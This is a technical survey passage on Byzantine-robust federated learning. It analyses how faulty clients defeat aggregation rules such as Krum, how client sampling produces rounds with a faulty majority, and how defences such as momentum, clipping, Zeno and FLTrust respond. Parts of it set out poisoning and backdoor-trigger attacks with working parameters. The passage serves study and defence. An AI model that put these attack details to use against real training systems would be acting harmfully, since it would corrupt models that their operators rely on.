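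Even smaller shifts can plant a backdoor, a hidden wrong response to a trigger the attackers choose. Twelve faulty workers out of 51 kept their changes within 0.2 standard deviations and trained the model to misclassify images with a bright square in one corner. With Krum, the model gave 95 per cent of such CIFAR-10 images the attackers' label, while its accuracy on ordinary images was 52.5 per cent.

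In the reviews NeurIPS published of *A Little Is Enough* (2019), one reviewer asked whether it was a tautology that defences fail outside their working assumptions. The paper's experiments don't contradict the 2017 theorem, which assumes that the gradient is large compared with the noise. But while an operator sets f̂ and can count the workers, Krum doesn't check the noise, so a server can respect the threshold and still violate the assumption about noise.

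### Updates that point backwards

A third attack reverses the update. In *Fall of Empires* (2019), Xie, Koyejo and Gupta have every faulty worker send −ε times the average honest gradient. If Krum selects that vector, the server updates the model in a direction that increases the loss. The silent worker is the case ε = 0.

In a one-dimensional example, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three faulty workers all send −0.1. With f̂ = 3, each value's score is the sum of its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours. The faulty values each score 0.0244, and the best honest value, 0, scores 0.0304. Krum picks the value with the lowest score, so it outputs −0.1, although the honest mean is about 0.22.

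In training on CIFAR-10 with 11 of 25 workers faulty, which is exactly Krum's limit, Krum failed when ε was small and at ε = 1, but withstood ε = 10. The distance limit for identical vectors explains the difference. The reversed vector −εg lies (1 + ε)‖g‖ from the true gradient g, and Krum can select a vector sent by 11 colluders at a distance of up to √11, or about 3.3, times the noise level. At ε = 1 the attack therefore succeeds once the gradient is shorter than about 1.7 times the noise level, but at ε = 10 the gradient has to be shorter than 0.3 times that level. Xie and colleagues point out that the 2017 experiments used reversed vectors only at a large scale, where Krum rejects them.

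*Fall of Empires* presents these results as curves without accuracy figures. Allouah and colleagues later measured an optimised version of the attack on MNIST, with four faulty workers out of 17 and very different data on each worker. Krum reached 10.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.0 per cent for plain averaging with no faulty workers.

Xie and colleagues conclude that an aggregation rule's output should have a non-negative expected inner product with the true gradient, because a bounded distance between the two is not enough. The 2017 definition already includes a stricter version of this requirement, but the attack works where the gradient is too small for Krum's proof to apply.

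### Momentum at the workers

All these attacks hide in the noise of the honest vectors, so one reply is to reduce that noise before the server makes its selection. With worker momentum, each honest worker sends a running average of its gradient estimates:

m(t) = β · m(t−1) + (1 − β) · g(t).

Here g(t) is the worker's new estimate and β is a number between 0 and 1. If the true gradient changes slowly, the typical error shrinks by a factor of √((1 + β)/(1 − β)), which is about 4.4 for β = 0.9 and 14 for β = 0.99. In the silent-worker example with β = 0.99, the gradient would have to be 14 times shorter before Krum output zero. Momentum that the server applies after aggregation doesn't have this benefit, because Krum has already selected a vector.

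A larger β also makes the running average lag further behind the current model, because it gives more weight to gradients from earlier versions. Farhadkhani and colleagues balance the two effects by tying β to the step size. For honest workers with the same data distribution, they prove that the expected squared gradient falls towards zero in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. The result covers Krum* for every f below n/2 and doesn't require the gradient to exceed the noise. In this setting, a correct threshold together with momentum therefore ensures that training approaches a flat point, but that point can still be a poor model, which was El Mhamdi and colleagues' original objection.

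Farhadkhani and colleagues tested Krum* and several other rules on CIFAR-10 with five faulty workers out of 25. With momentum (β = 0.99), the robust rules came close to the accuracy of training without faults under four attacks, including the small shift and the reversed gradient. Without momentum, the small shift badly damaged training.

*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) extends the idea by applying momentum twice, which roughly halves the remaining variance when new gradients have a small weight. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) also extends it, applying robust aggregation of worker momentums to Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises its update matrices.

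### Averaging before selection

Momentum can't remove differences between workers' vectors that come from their data, because those differences persist from round to round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, average across workers instead. The server randomly divides the vectors into small buckets, averages each bucket, and passes the averages to Krum or another rule. The averages of honest buckets differ less from one another than the individual honest vectors do.

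But a single faulty worker can corrupt a whole bucket, so bucketing lowers the number of faulty workers that Krum can tolerate. With 20 workers in pairs, Krum receives ten vectors, and f̂ can be at most 3. Four faulty workers in different pairs exceed that limit, whereas Krum on the original 20 vectors could be set to tolerate eight.

Nearest-neighbour mixing still passes n vectors to Krum and doesn't depend on a random grouping. Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods in the MNIST experiment with four faulty workers out of 17. The table gives the highest test accuracy (%) reached during training, averaged over five runs.

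| Attack | Krum alone | Bucketing, then Krum | Mixing, then Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift in every parameter | 10.2 | 44.8 | 78.3 |
| Reversed average gradient | 10.3 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Training on false labels | 12.8 | 56.2 | 93.1 |
| Own gradient with reversed sign | 51.2 | 47.5 | 82.4 |
| Copying an honest worker | 86.8 | 94.9 | 97.7 |

All honest workers in these runs used momentum with β = 0.9, so momentum of that strength didn't protect Krum when the data differed widely. Mixing helped against every attack, but its worst result was still 28 points below training without faults.

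Krum's first three results are also close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The table reports the best accuracy reached at any point in training, so in these cases the model trained with Krum never did much better than guessing.

### Krum with heterogeneous data and no attacker

Krum sometimes performs poorly even without an attack. In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, most of which held images from only a few classes. The server sampled ten clients per round, and in the attack runs two of those ten were faulty, which is within Krum's limit of three.

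Averaged over all rounds, Krum's accuracy was 26.8 per cent without any attack and between 26.4 and 27.8 per cent under six different attacks. Without an attack, Multi-Krum reached 51.7 per cent, the trimmed mean 55.2 per cent and the geometric median (the point with the smallest sum of distances to all vectors) 57.8 per cent. Someone who tested Krum only under attack would have wrongly attributed the loss to the attackers, although Krum itself caused it. When each client holds only a few classes, the single update that Krum selects teaches the model little about the other classes. These averages include slow progress in early rounds, so they don't give the final accuracy.

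Bulyan reached 39.0 per cent without an attack. It allows at most one faulty worker out of ten, so the runs with an attack exceeded its limit but stayed within Krum's.

Tripathi and colleagues propose SpectralKrum, which compares updates only along the main directions of past updates. It then applies Krum's scoring, filters the selected updates and averages those that remain. It did much better than Krum, with 44.5 per cent when nobody attacked, but at best matched Multi-Krum under the attacks. Much of the improvement over Krum may therefore come from averaging several clients' updates rather than from the new comparison. SpectralKrum also took about 1.3 seconds per round, against 8 milliseconds for Multi-Krum.

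The 2026 tests described earlier point the same way, both on aircraft engines without attackers and in Wang and colleagues' correctly configured CIFAR-10 runs.

### From a bounded to an unbounded error

For a server with n = 20 and f̂ = 3, the limits on the error from identical vectors rise gradually as f passes f̂. Three colluders can get their vector selected at a distance of up to 1.14 times the noise level √d·σ from the true gradient, four at up to 1.22 times and five at up to 1.34 times. With six colluders, capture becomes possible.

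Below the point of capture, the possible error depends on how much the honest vectors differ. Larger batches, momentum and mixing can all reduce this error, and it would be zero if the honest vectors were identical. Above that point, even identical honest vectors would not limit the error.

The finished model can be almost as bad when the threshold is respected as when it is exceeded. Faulty workers can repeat a bounded error in the same direction every round, and this was enough to ruin training in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

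## Probability analysis: rounds that exceed the threshold through client sampling

When a server samples clients at random, many rounds can exceed Krum's threshold even if few clients in the population are faulty. If 20 of 100 clients are faulty and the server samples ten per round with f̂ = 3, about 11 per cent of rounds contain more than three faulty clients. Krum withstands most of these rounds because honest clients are still a majority of the sample. But in about 2.5 per cent of all rounds, at least half the sample is faulty, and capture becomes possible. Over 500 rounds, at least one such round is almost certain.

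### Counting the faulty clients in a sample

Let N be the number of clients in the population and M the number of faulty ones among them. The server picks n different clients at random, and every set of n clients is equally likely. The number of faulty clients in the sample, f, then follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(f = k) = C(M, k) · C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the samples with exactly k faulty and n − k honest clients, and the denominator counts all samples. For four faulty clients in the example, this gives

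C(20, 4) · C(80, 6) / C(100, 10) = 4,845 · 300,500,200 / 17,310,309,456,440 ≈ 0.084.

| Faulty clients among the ten | Probability | Average number of rounds in 500 | Situation at f̂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 89.0% | 445 | within the threshold |
| 4 | 8.4% | 42 | threshold exceeded, honest majority |
| 5 | 2.2% | 11 | tie |
| 6 or more | 0.4% | 2 | faulty majority |

If a given type of round occurs with probability P and the server draws each round's sample independently, the chance of at least one such round in T rounds is 1 − (1 − P)ᵀ. Over 500 rounds, the chance of at least one faulty majority is 86 per cent, and the chance that every round has an honest majority is about one in 400,000. Some rounds will almost certainly exceed f̂.

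Larger samples reduce the risk quickly, because the faulty share of a large sample seldom strays far from 20 per cent.

| Clients sampled from 100 | Rounds in which at least half are faulty | Chance of at least one in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | over 99.999% |
| 20 | 0.065% | 28% |
| 30 | 0.0004% | 0.2% |
| 41 or more | none | 0% |

The last row needs no probability, since 20 faulty clients can't make up half of 41.

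### Which rounds Krum withstands

In the 42 or so rounds with four faulty clients in the sample of ten, the number of faulty clients exceeds f̂ = 3, but they can't capture Krum, by the same argument as for five colluders out of 20. If Krum selects a faulty vector, that vector's distance from the nearest honest vector is at most about 1.6 times the largest distance between two honest vectors.

This protection disappears with five faulty clients. If they all send the same vector, its score and the score of the nearest honest vector both include the long distance between the two. The honest vector's score also includes distances to other honest vectors, which are rarely zero, so the faulty vector has the lower score and is selected however far away it is.

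Capture is therefore possible in about one round in 39. Multi-Krum with m = n − f̂ = 7 already fails at four faulty clients, so it is exposed in 11 per cent of rounds, or about 55 rounds in 500. With m = 6 or less, Multi-Krum is exposed in the same rounds as Krum.

Later rounds can't easily repair the damage from a captured round, because an honest update moves the model by an ordinary step and can't undo a displacement a million times as long. Even if the faulty clients only reset the model to its starting point, an average of 39 rounds of training pass before they can reset it again.

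### How many clients to sample

The most cautious approach is to sample enough clients that every possible draw stays below the threshold. *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (2020) analyses a method that tolerates faulty clients if they make up less than a quarter of the sample. To guarantee this in every round, the sample must be more than four times as large as the total number of faulty clients. With 20 faulty clients, that means sampling at least 81 of the 100, which removes most of the benefit of sampling. The paper notes that drawing all the faulty clients at once is unlikely.

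Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, accept a small risk instead. Let q = M/N be the faulty share of the population, T the number of rounds, and ε the accepted probability that any round exceeds f̂. For q < f̂/n < 1/2, their condition on the sample size is

n ≥ ln(T/ε) / D(f̂/n, q),

where

D(a, q) = a · ln(a/q) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − q)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Here it compares two biased coins that land heads with probabilities a and q. It is zero when a = q and grows as a moves away from q. Sampling the whole population also satisfies the condition, for any value of D.

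A standard bound on the hypergeometric distribution gives P(f ≥ an) ≤ exp(−n · D(a, q)) for any share a above q. The chance that f reaches an in at least one of T rounds is at most T times the chance in a single round, so it is at most ε whenever T · exp(−n · D(a, q)) ≤ ε. Solving this inequality for n gives the condition.

Because f̂ and n both appear on the right-hand side, the condition doesn't directly say how many clients to sample. Allouah and colleagues therefore derive a threshold above which some f̂ below n/2 always works:

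n ≥ ⌈ln(4T/ε) / D(1/2, q)⌉ + 2.

The brackets mean rounding up. If 10 per cent of clients are faulty, D(1/2, 0.1) = ½ · ln(1/0.36) ≈ 0.511. For 500 rounds and 99 per cent confidence, ln(4 · 500/0.01) is about 12.21. The ratio is 23.9, which rounds up to 24, so the threshold is 26 clients. With 1,500 rounds it is 29. Training three times as long requires only three more clients per round, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

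Allouah and colleagues set f̂ to 11 in their experiments with 26 clients per round. The printed condition would give 12, because it also rules out rounds with exactly f̂ faulty clients, which the rule can tolerate. If one applies the same bound only to rounds with more than f̂ faulty clients, 11 is enough. This is also the largest value that the original Krum allows for 26 vectors.

The exact hypergeometric formula permits smaller samples than the bound does. If 15 of 150 clients are faulty, sampling 15 clients per round keeps the chance of a faulty majority in any of 500 rounds below 1 per cent. If 26 clients are sampled, f̂ = 9 is enough for the same confidence. An operator who knows N and has a reliable upper limit on M can compute these numbers directly and avoid setting f̂ higher than necessary.

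The smallest acceptable sample is rarely the best, because it forces f̂ close to half of n, where the robustness guarantees are weakest. Suppose 200 of 1,000 clients are faulty, again with 500 rounds and 99 per cent confidence. The threshold is 57 clients, and the printed condition then requires f̂ = 28, which gives Krum* an upper bound on κ* of about 169. Allouah and colleagues give a second, larger threshold, above which the error bound is within a constant factor of the best possible. In this example it is 186 clients, with f̂ = 65, and the upper bound for Krum* falls to about 12.6.

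These guarantees all depend on q, the share of faulty clients in the population. If the operator assumes 10 per cent but the true share is 20 per cent, a sample of 26 is far below the 57 that the formula requires. With sampling, the operator still has to make an assumption, but about the population rather than the number of faults per round.

### A test on handwritten characters

Allouah and colleagues varied the number of clients sampled per round from 1 to 56 while training on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. Of the 150 clients, 30 were faulty. Training lasted 500 rounds, and the server combined nearest-neighbour mixing with the trimmed mean. They report that training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients.

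In rounds with at most f̂ faulty clients, the attackers reverse the sign of their updates. In rounds with more than f̂, the experiment assumes the attackers have control and sets every model parameter to zero. The results therefore show how often the sampling produced such a round, but not whether real attackers could have taken over.

For this combination of rules, the assumption is reasonable. If ten clients are faulty in a sample of 21 with f̂ = 9, mixing averages 12 vectors at a time, but only 11 clients are honest. Every average therefore includes at least one faulty vector, and the attackers can move all the averages arbitrarily far. The original Krum would withstand ten faulty clients at the same setting, so the experiment would overstate its failures.

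A single reset ruins training because, when every weight is zero, this network's gradients are also zero except for the last layer's biases, so honest clients can't restart the learning. The chance that a run fails is therefore at least the chance that one or more of its 500 rounds include more than f̂ faulty clients, which the hypergeometric formula gives exactly.

| Clients sampled | f̂ | Chance that at least one of 500 rounds exceeds f̂ |
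|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 88% |
| 21 | 9 | 61% |
| 26 | 12 | 6% |
| 31 | 14 | 2% |

The risk falls most steeply between 21 and 26 clients. Most runs with 26 clients should have avoided a reset under the stated rules, so the reported boundary at 30 probably depends partly on which clients the server happened to draw.

Allouah and colleagues say the experiment confirms their theorem that very small samples fail. For these settings, though, the theorem's formula rules out only samples of three or fewer clients, while their sufficient threshold is 57. The observed boundary lies between these values and doesn't closely confirm either.

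### Limiting the damage from a captured round

The impossibility proof shows that no rule using only the current round's vectors can withstand a faulty majority, but a server can limit how far any single round moves its estimate. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) do this in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* by having clients send changes in their gradients instead of the gradients themselves.

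The server keeps an estimate g of the gradient and uses it to update the model from x(k) to x(k+1). In most rounds it then does the following:

1. It samples a small group of clients. Each honest client computes how much its gradient changed between x(k) and x(k+1), using a small batch of data.
2. The server clips each change, which means that it shortens any vector longer than a limit λ to length λ and leaves the others alone.
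3. The server combines the clipped vectors with a robust rule and adds the result to g.

The limit is λ = 2L · ‖x(k+1) − x(k)‖, where L bounds how fast gradients can change as the model moves. An honest client's change is at most L · ‖x(k+1) − x(k)‖, half the limit, so clipping leaves it intact unless the clients also compress their messages. Even if every sampled client is faulty, a rule that outputs one of its inputs can change g by at most λ. λ shrinks as training settles and the model moves less.

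Errors in g persist, however, because each round adds to the previous estimate. The server therefore recomputes g from scratch with a small probability r in each round. To do this, it must sample enough clients to guarantee that the faulty share stays within the rule's tolerance. With 20 faulty clients and a tolerance of 30 per cent, it must sample at least 67 clients, each of which must compute a gradient on all its data.

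Less frequent full rounds save computation and communication, but they weaken the guarantee. The permitted step size shrinks roughly in proportion to r, and when honest clients have different data, the bound on the error that remains after training grows in proportion to 1/r. Allouah and colleagues point out that keeping the computation comparable to ordinary training would require r to be about one divided by the number of data points per client. For clients with a lot of data, the remaining error could then be very large.

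Malinovsky and colleagues also designed the shift-back attack, which needs only occasional majorities. Faulty clients follow the protocol until they form a majority of the sample, then send a vector that pushes the model back to its starting point. The first test trained a simple classifier with 15 honest and five faulty clients, all with the same data, and the server sampled four clients per round. By the hypergeometric formula, at least three of the four are faulty in only 3.2 per cent of rounds. Those rounds were enough to keep the unclipped method near its starting point, while the clipped method converged to the correct solution.

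This attack is hard to detect from a client's past behaviour because faulty clients behave honestly about 97 per cent of the time. It also does not require enormous vectors, so a fixed limit on vector length may not stop it.

For neural networks, Malinovsky and colleagues used a different version, because methods like this, which rely on occasional full gradients, work poorly there. It clips the difference between each client's momentum and the server's previous output, but has no convergence proof. On MNIST with five faulty clients out of 20, neither the median nor the geometric median withstood the shift-back attack without clipping. They didn't test Krum. Clipping would limit the length of the vector Krum selects, but wouldn't make Krum less likely to select a faulty client's vector.

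### Restoring an honest majority from memory

Another approach keeps faulty clients in the minority by aggregating vectors from the whole population in every round. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) proposes DeMoA, in which the server stores every client's latest momentum vector. Clients sampled in a round replace their stored vectors, and the server reuses the old vectors of the rest. If five of 25 clients are faulty, the aggregation rule always receives 25 vectors, at most five of them faulty, even when every client sampled in a round is faulty.

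Each client takes part independently with probability p. Its stored vector m changes as follows:

- if the client takes part, m(t) = (1 − αp) · m(t−1) + α · g(t), where g(t) is its new gradient estimate and α is a constant between 0 and 1;
- if it doesn't, m(t) = (1 − αp) · m(t−1).

The server can apply the second line by itself, so the method needs no extra communication. Averaged over the random participation, a new gradient has weight αp and the old momentum has weight 1 − αp, as in ordinary momentum. Shrinking the vectors of absent clients makes the weight on the old vector the same whether or not the client takes part. Otsuka and colleagues show that this removes one source of random variation.

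Storing vectors also addresses a problem with the worker momentum that protects Krum under full participation. Allouah and colleagues note that a client in a large federated system may take part in only a few rounds, so relying on its earlier gradients is impractical. DeMoA still uses old gradients, but they become less accurate as the model's parameters move away from those the client used to compute them.

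Otsuka and colleagues tested the method with five faulty clients out of 25. They compared it with two standard methods, one with momentum and one without, each using a robust rule instead of the average. They also included the clipping method for neural networks. Their main figures use centred clipping, a rule that limits how far each vector can move the result from the previous round's output.

At p = 0.5 on MNIST, the first faulty majority came in the third of ten epochs (passes through the data), and the two standard methods had collapsed by the fourth. At p = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a faulty majority came in the first epoch, and both collapsed immediately. DeMoA remained stable and reached the highest accuracy in most settings. The clipping method also generally avoided collapse, but with lower accuracy, and it sometimes failed badly when clients had different data.

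Each client takes part independently, so the binomial distribution explains the difference between the two participation rates. At p = 0.1, an average of 2.5 clients take part, and faulty clients outnumber honest ones in 7.4 per cent of rounds, or about one in 13. At p = 0.5, they outnumber them in about one round in 2,200. The MNIST runs lasted 300 rounds, so at this rate about 13 per cent of them would contain a strict faulty majority, or 46 per cent if ties count. The collapse at p = 0.5 therefore shows the damage one bad round can do, but a typical run of that length might not contain such a round.

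Otsuka and colleagues also tested Krum, but they plot the results as curves in an appendix and report no accuracy figures. The curves are labelled Multi-Krum, although the rule defined in the appendix is the original Krum with 18 neighbours, the correct number for n = 25 and f̂ = 5. They describe the trends for Krum, the median and the geometric median as similar to those for centred clipping, but add that DeMoA performs poorly with certain rules when participation is low relative to the share of faulty clients. The Krum results are therefore weaker evidence than the main figures.

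Krum may perform poorly partly because random participation makes the stored vectors differ. Suppose every honest client always computes the same exact gradient g. With α = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the stored vectors average g over time, but they typically deviate from it by about 65 per cent of its length, because some clients have just taken part while the vectors of others have shrunk for many rounds. Averaging would cancel much of this variation, but Krum passes on a single vector, and the variation can make attackers' vectors hard to tell from honest ones. A smaller α reduces the variation but relies more on old gradients.

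The convergence proof assumes that all clients take part in the first round. If the server instead set every stored vector to zero at the start, then with p = 0.1 most of them would still be zero after the first few rounds. Krum would output zero, just as it does when a majority of workers are silent, and the model wouldn't move until enough clients had taken part.

The theorem for DeMoA requires a much smaller share of faulty clients than the experiments used. In Otsuka and colleagues' illustrative example, the share must be below 1/(600(1 − p)), or about 0.2 per cent at p = 0.1. They call the condition mild because it doesn't become stricter without limit as participation falls. The experiments had 20 per cent faulty clients, about a hundred times the example's bound, so DeMoA's success in them is an empirical result that the theorem doesn't cover.

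Storage is the main practical drawback. The server must store one model-sized vector per client, which is easy with 25 clients but hard with a million phones. The server must also recognise returning clients, because an attacker who could register repeatedly would fill the memory with faulty vectors.

### Violated conditions and actual failures

Exceeding the threshold in one round doesn't always harm the model. Maric and Abbas (2026) distinguish exposure from damage in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*. They call a round exposed if its set of participants violates, or comes close to violating, the conditions for the aggregation rule's guarantee. Whether an exposed round damages the model also depends on the rule, the attack, the honest updates and the model's current state.

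They study networks, such as those that include satellites, where the number of participants varies from round to round. They assume that each client takes part independently with probability p, apply the hypergeometric formula to each possible number of participants, and average the results. With 200 clients, 15 per cent of them faulty, and an average of four participants (p = 0.02), more than 21 per cent of rounds have a faulty share of at least 0.33, the tolerance they assume. Their simulation of 50,000 rounds per setting agrees with the formula.

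Many of these exposed rounds pose little danger to a rule such as the median. With three participants, for example, one faulty client exceeds a share of 0.33, but the median of the three values still lies within the range of the honest ones. By the same formula, faulty clients make up at least half of the participants in about 10 per cent of rounds, less than half the exposure rate.

Krum also has a problem when few clients take part, since it needs at least five vectors to tolerate even one faulty client. At p = 0.02, about 62 per cent of rounds with any participants have fewer than five. In those rounds, a fixed f̂ of 1 or more would violate Krum's requirement on n, however many participants are faulty.

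Maric and Abbas also simulate learning in MATLAB, though they train no neural network and report no results for Krum. The server uses the coordinate-wise median to estimate a parameter vector over 300 rounds, while faulty clients reverse the sign of their updates. The squared error fell below 0.001 with 60 participants on average, but with six it levelled off at about 0.01 and kept fluctuating. Repeated rounds above the threshold left a larger error but did not make the estimate diverge, a much milder outcome than in the FEMNIST experiment, where a single bad round set the whole model to zero. However, sign reversal is a weak attack, and a faulty majority that sent enormous vectors could have moved the median arbitrarily far.

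Discarding every round with fewer than eight participants removed the large errors in their simulation but slowed learning, because only about a quarter of rounds have eight or more participants when the average is six. Storing updates until eight had arrived restored most of the speed. Neither remedy rules out a bad round, because a group of eight still has about a 2 per cent chance of containing four or more faulty clients.

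For Krum, Maric and Abbas recommend a minimum of 2f + 3 participants, with f set to the expected number of faulty ones. That leaves too little margin, because the actual number often exceeds the average. In the example with 20 faulty clients out of 100, a sample of ten contains two faulty clients on average but more than two in 32 per cent of rounds. An operator should instead choose f̂ from the upper end of the distribution, as in the condition of Allouah and colleagues.

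All these calculations assume that faulty clients are no more likely to take part than honest ones. Maric and Abbas also consider attackers who choose when to participate. If faulty clients take part with probability p_B and honest ones with probability p_H, the faulty share of the participants is approximately

M · p_B / (M · p_B + (N − M) · p_H).

If 20 of 100 clients are faulty, they make up half of the participants on average when they are four times as likely as honest clients to take part. Attackers can reach this ratio without manipulating the server. For example, honest phones might respond to only a quarter of the server's requests because they are often offline or low on battery, while attackers always respond.

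Attackers may also skip rounds when many honest clients are present and join together when few are. The average share of faulty clients can then be low even though some rounds have a faulty majority. The formula for 500 independent rounds no longer applies, and a larger target sample helps only if enough honest clients respond.

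## Methods for training with a faulty majority

If at least half the workers are faulty in every round, no rule that uses only the vectors they send can guarantee a good model. Storing old vectors helps only when the faulty majority is temporary. Training can still succeed if the server has a small set of trusted data, or if it keeps several candidate models and honest workers choose among them using their own data. Giving the same computation to several workers and comparing their answers fails against a coordinated majority.

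### Scoring updates by the loss on trusted data

With trusted data, the server can check whether an update actually improves the model. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, score each received vector V by how much it would reduce the loss on a few trusted examples:

score(V) = Q̂(x) − Q̂(x − γV) − ρ‖V‖².

Here x is the current model, γ is the step size and Q̂ is the average loss on the trusted examples. The last term, with a small weight ρ, penalises long vectors. The server discards the b vectors with the lowest scores and averages the rest. It draws new examples after the vectors arrive, so faulty workers can't tailor their vectors to those examples.

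For example, suppose the loss is ½(x − 1)², the model is at x = 0 and the step size is 0.1. Eight honest workers send the gradient, −1, and 12 faulty workers send +1. Krum would select +1 because the identical faulty vectors are a majority. But an honest vector would reduce the loss from 0.5 to 0.405, while a faulty one would raise it to 0.605. With b = 12, Zeno therefore averages the eight honest vectors.

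Zeno still has a design threshold, b. With b = 11 in the example, the server averages nine vectors, at least one of which is faulty, so the faulty workers can move the average arbitrarily far by sending longer vectors. Unlike the corresponding setting in Krum, b can be as high as n − 1, and Zeno then needs only one honest worker.

Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, 12 of them faulty, and four trusted examples per round. When all the faulty workers sent the same reversed gradient, Zeno was the only method that didn't diverge. They present these results as curves without accuracy figures. In a run with eight faulty workers, a single trusted example per round was enough.

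Their theorem also implies that one trusted example is enough, but Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, found an error in its proof. The proof treats the loss on the trusted examples as an unbiased estimate of the true loss after the update, but the server used those same examples to choose the update, so the estimate is biased towards that update. Molodtsov and colleagues propose BANT, which weights each vector by how much it reduces the loss on the trusted examples and does not require setting b. BANT's error bound includes a term roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of trusted examples.

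### Comparing updates with a reference direction

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use trusted data to judge the direction of an update. The server trains on its own small dataset, called the root dataset, just as a client would, and obtains a reference update g₀. It then does the following:

1. It gives each client's update a trust score, the cosine of the angle between that update and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative.
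2. It rescales every update to the length of g₀.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

FLTrust needs no estimate of the number of faulty clients. Its output can't be longer than g₀, so no number of faulty clients can move the model arbitrarily far in a single round.

With 100 clients and 100 root examples, FLTrust tolerated up to 90 per cent malicious clients on MNIST. Under an attack optimised against FLTrust, it tolerated up to 60 per cent on CIFAR-10 and up to 40 per cent on smartphone sensor data. The root examples alone were not enough to train a good model, giving an error of 21 per cent on MNIST, compared with 5 per cent for FLTrust without an attack.

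### Too few or unrepresentative trusted data

Cao and colleagues varied the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples and found that using more than 100 helped only slightly. The dataset's composition mattered much more. The table shows the test error in per cent as the share of root examples from one class increases. In the columns with an attack, 20 per cent of clients were malicious and used the attack optimised against FLTrust.

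| Root examples from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (representative) | 5 | 6 | 18 | 20 |
| 40% | 6 | 8 | 18 | 27 |
| 60% | 8 | 13 | 21 | 68 |
| 80% | 11 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100% | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Badly chosen trusted data can be worse than none. On CIFAR-10, a root dataset with 80 per cent of its examples from one class made training fail even without an attack, while plain averaging with no trusted data had an error of 16 per cent. Guessing among the ten classes gives an error of 90 per cent.

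*FoggyTrust* (2026) attributes this failure to differences between clients. If the root data don't represent a client's data, that client's honest update can point away from the reference update and receive little or no trust.

### Recent tests and what trusted data can miss

*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) tested FLTrust with ten clients that trained the last layer of an image model to recognise sketches. The server had kept 1,000 examples from earlier central training. Malicious clients planted a backdoor that made the model label any sketch containing a small white pattern as a donut.

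When half the clients were malicious, the backdoor worked on 31.3 per cent of marked sketches under plain averaging and on 4.0 per cent under FLTrust. When all of them were malicious, the figures were 54.7 and 50.2 per cent. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested nothing in between, so their experiment doesn't cover the case where most, but not all, clients are malicious.

FLTrust never fully excluded a malicious client in these runs. When half the clients were malicious, the malicious clients had an average trust score of 0.16, compared with 0.43 for honest clients. Most of a malicious client's training data were clean, so its updates still pointed partly in the right direction. The backdoor's success rate was still rising when training stopped, from 3.0 per cent at round 40 to 4.0 per cent at round 50.

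Clients that design their vectors directly could do more damage. Suppose 90 of 100 clients are faulty and all send the same vector, which gets a trust score of 0.1, while each honest client scores 0.4. The faulty clients then have 9/13 (69 per cent) of the total weight. If the honest clients' deviations from the reference direction cancel, the output has a component of 0.19‖g₀‖ in that direction and 0.69‖g₀‖ in a direction the attackers chose. If this raises the loss on the root data, later reference updates will point against the change. But they won't correct a change that affects only inputs missing from the root data, such as those containing a backdoor trigger.

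Cao and colleagues also state a theorem that bounds FLTrust's final error for any number of malicious clients, but it can't be correct as printed. A counterexample is the loss ½‖x‖² with a root dataset so large that the reference update is practically exact. For a small step size, the theorem's bound then shrinks towards zero as training continues. But if every client is malicious and sends the same vector, at just under a right angle to the reference update, all trust scores are positive and the server takes full-length steps in that direction, each of which moves the model slightly farther from the minimum.

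Newer methods use trusted data in other ways. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FedGuard*, have each client train on a small public batch as well as its own data. Honest clients' models should then be confident on that batch, so the server excludes models whose confidence looks abnormal. The researchers report better results than existing robust methods on three datasets, with 90 per cent of clients malicious and seven kinds of attack occurring in every round. The server trains its detector on simulated versions of known attacks, so a new attack may get past it.

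In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) group clients by loss, using trusted data at the server. Their method needs only one honest client and no estimate of the number of malicious ones. It outperformed Krum and Multi-Krum on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### A short list of candidate models

A server without trusted data can't identify which of two equally large groups is honest, but it can keep a model for each. List-decodable learning uses this idea to return a short list of candidates, at least one of which is good. How long the list must be depends on the share of honest workers. If eight of 20 workers are honest, there can be at most two separate groups of that size, so two candidates may be enough.

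Liu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *LiD-FL*, apply this to federated learning. Their server keeps a list of k models and repeats four steps:

1. It picks one model and one client at random, and sends the model to the client.
2. The client trains the model on its own data, and the server adds the result to the list as an extra candidate.
3. Every client votes for the candidate with the lowest loss on its own validation data.
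4. The server removes the candidate with the fewest votes.

If a share s of the clients is honest, the list size k must be at least 1/s, rounded down. With 14 honest clients out of 35, a list of two is enough. Suppose there are three candidates and all the honest clients vote for the best one, giving it 14 votes. The 21 faulty clients don't have enough votes to give both of the other candidates more than ten, so the server removes one of those two.

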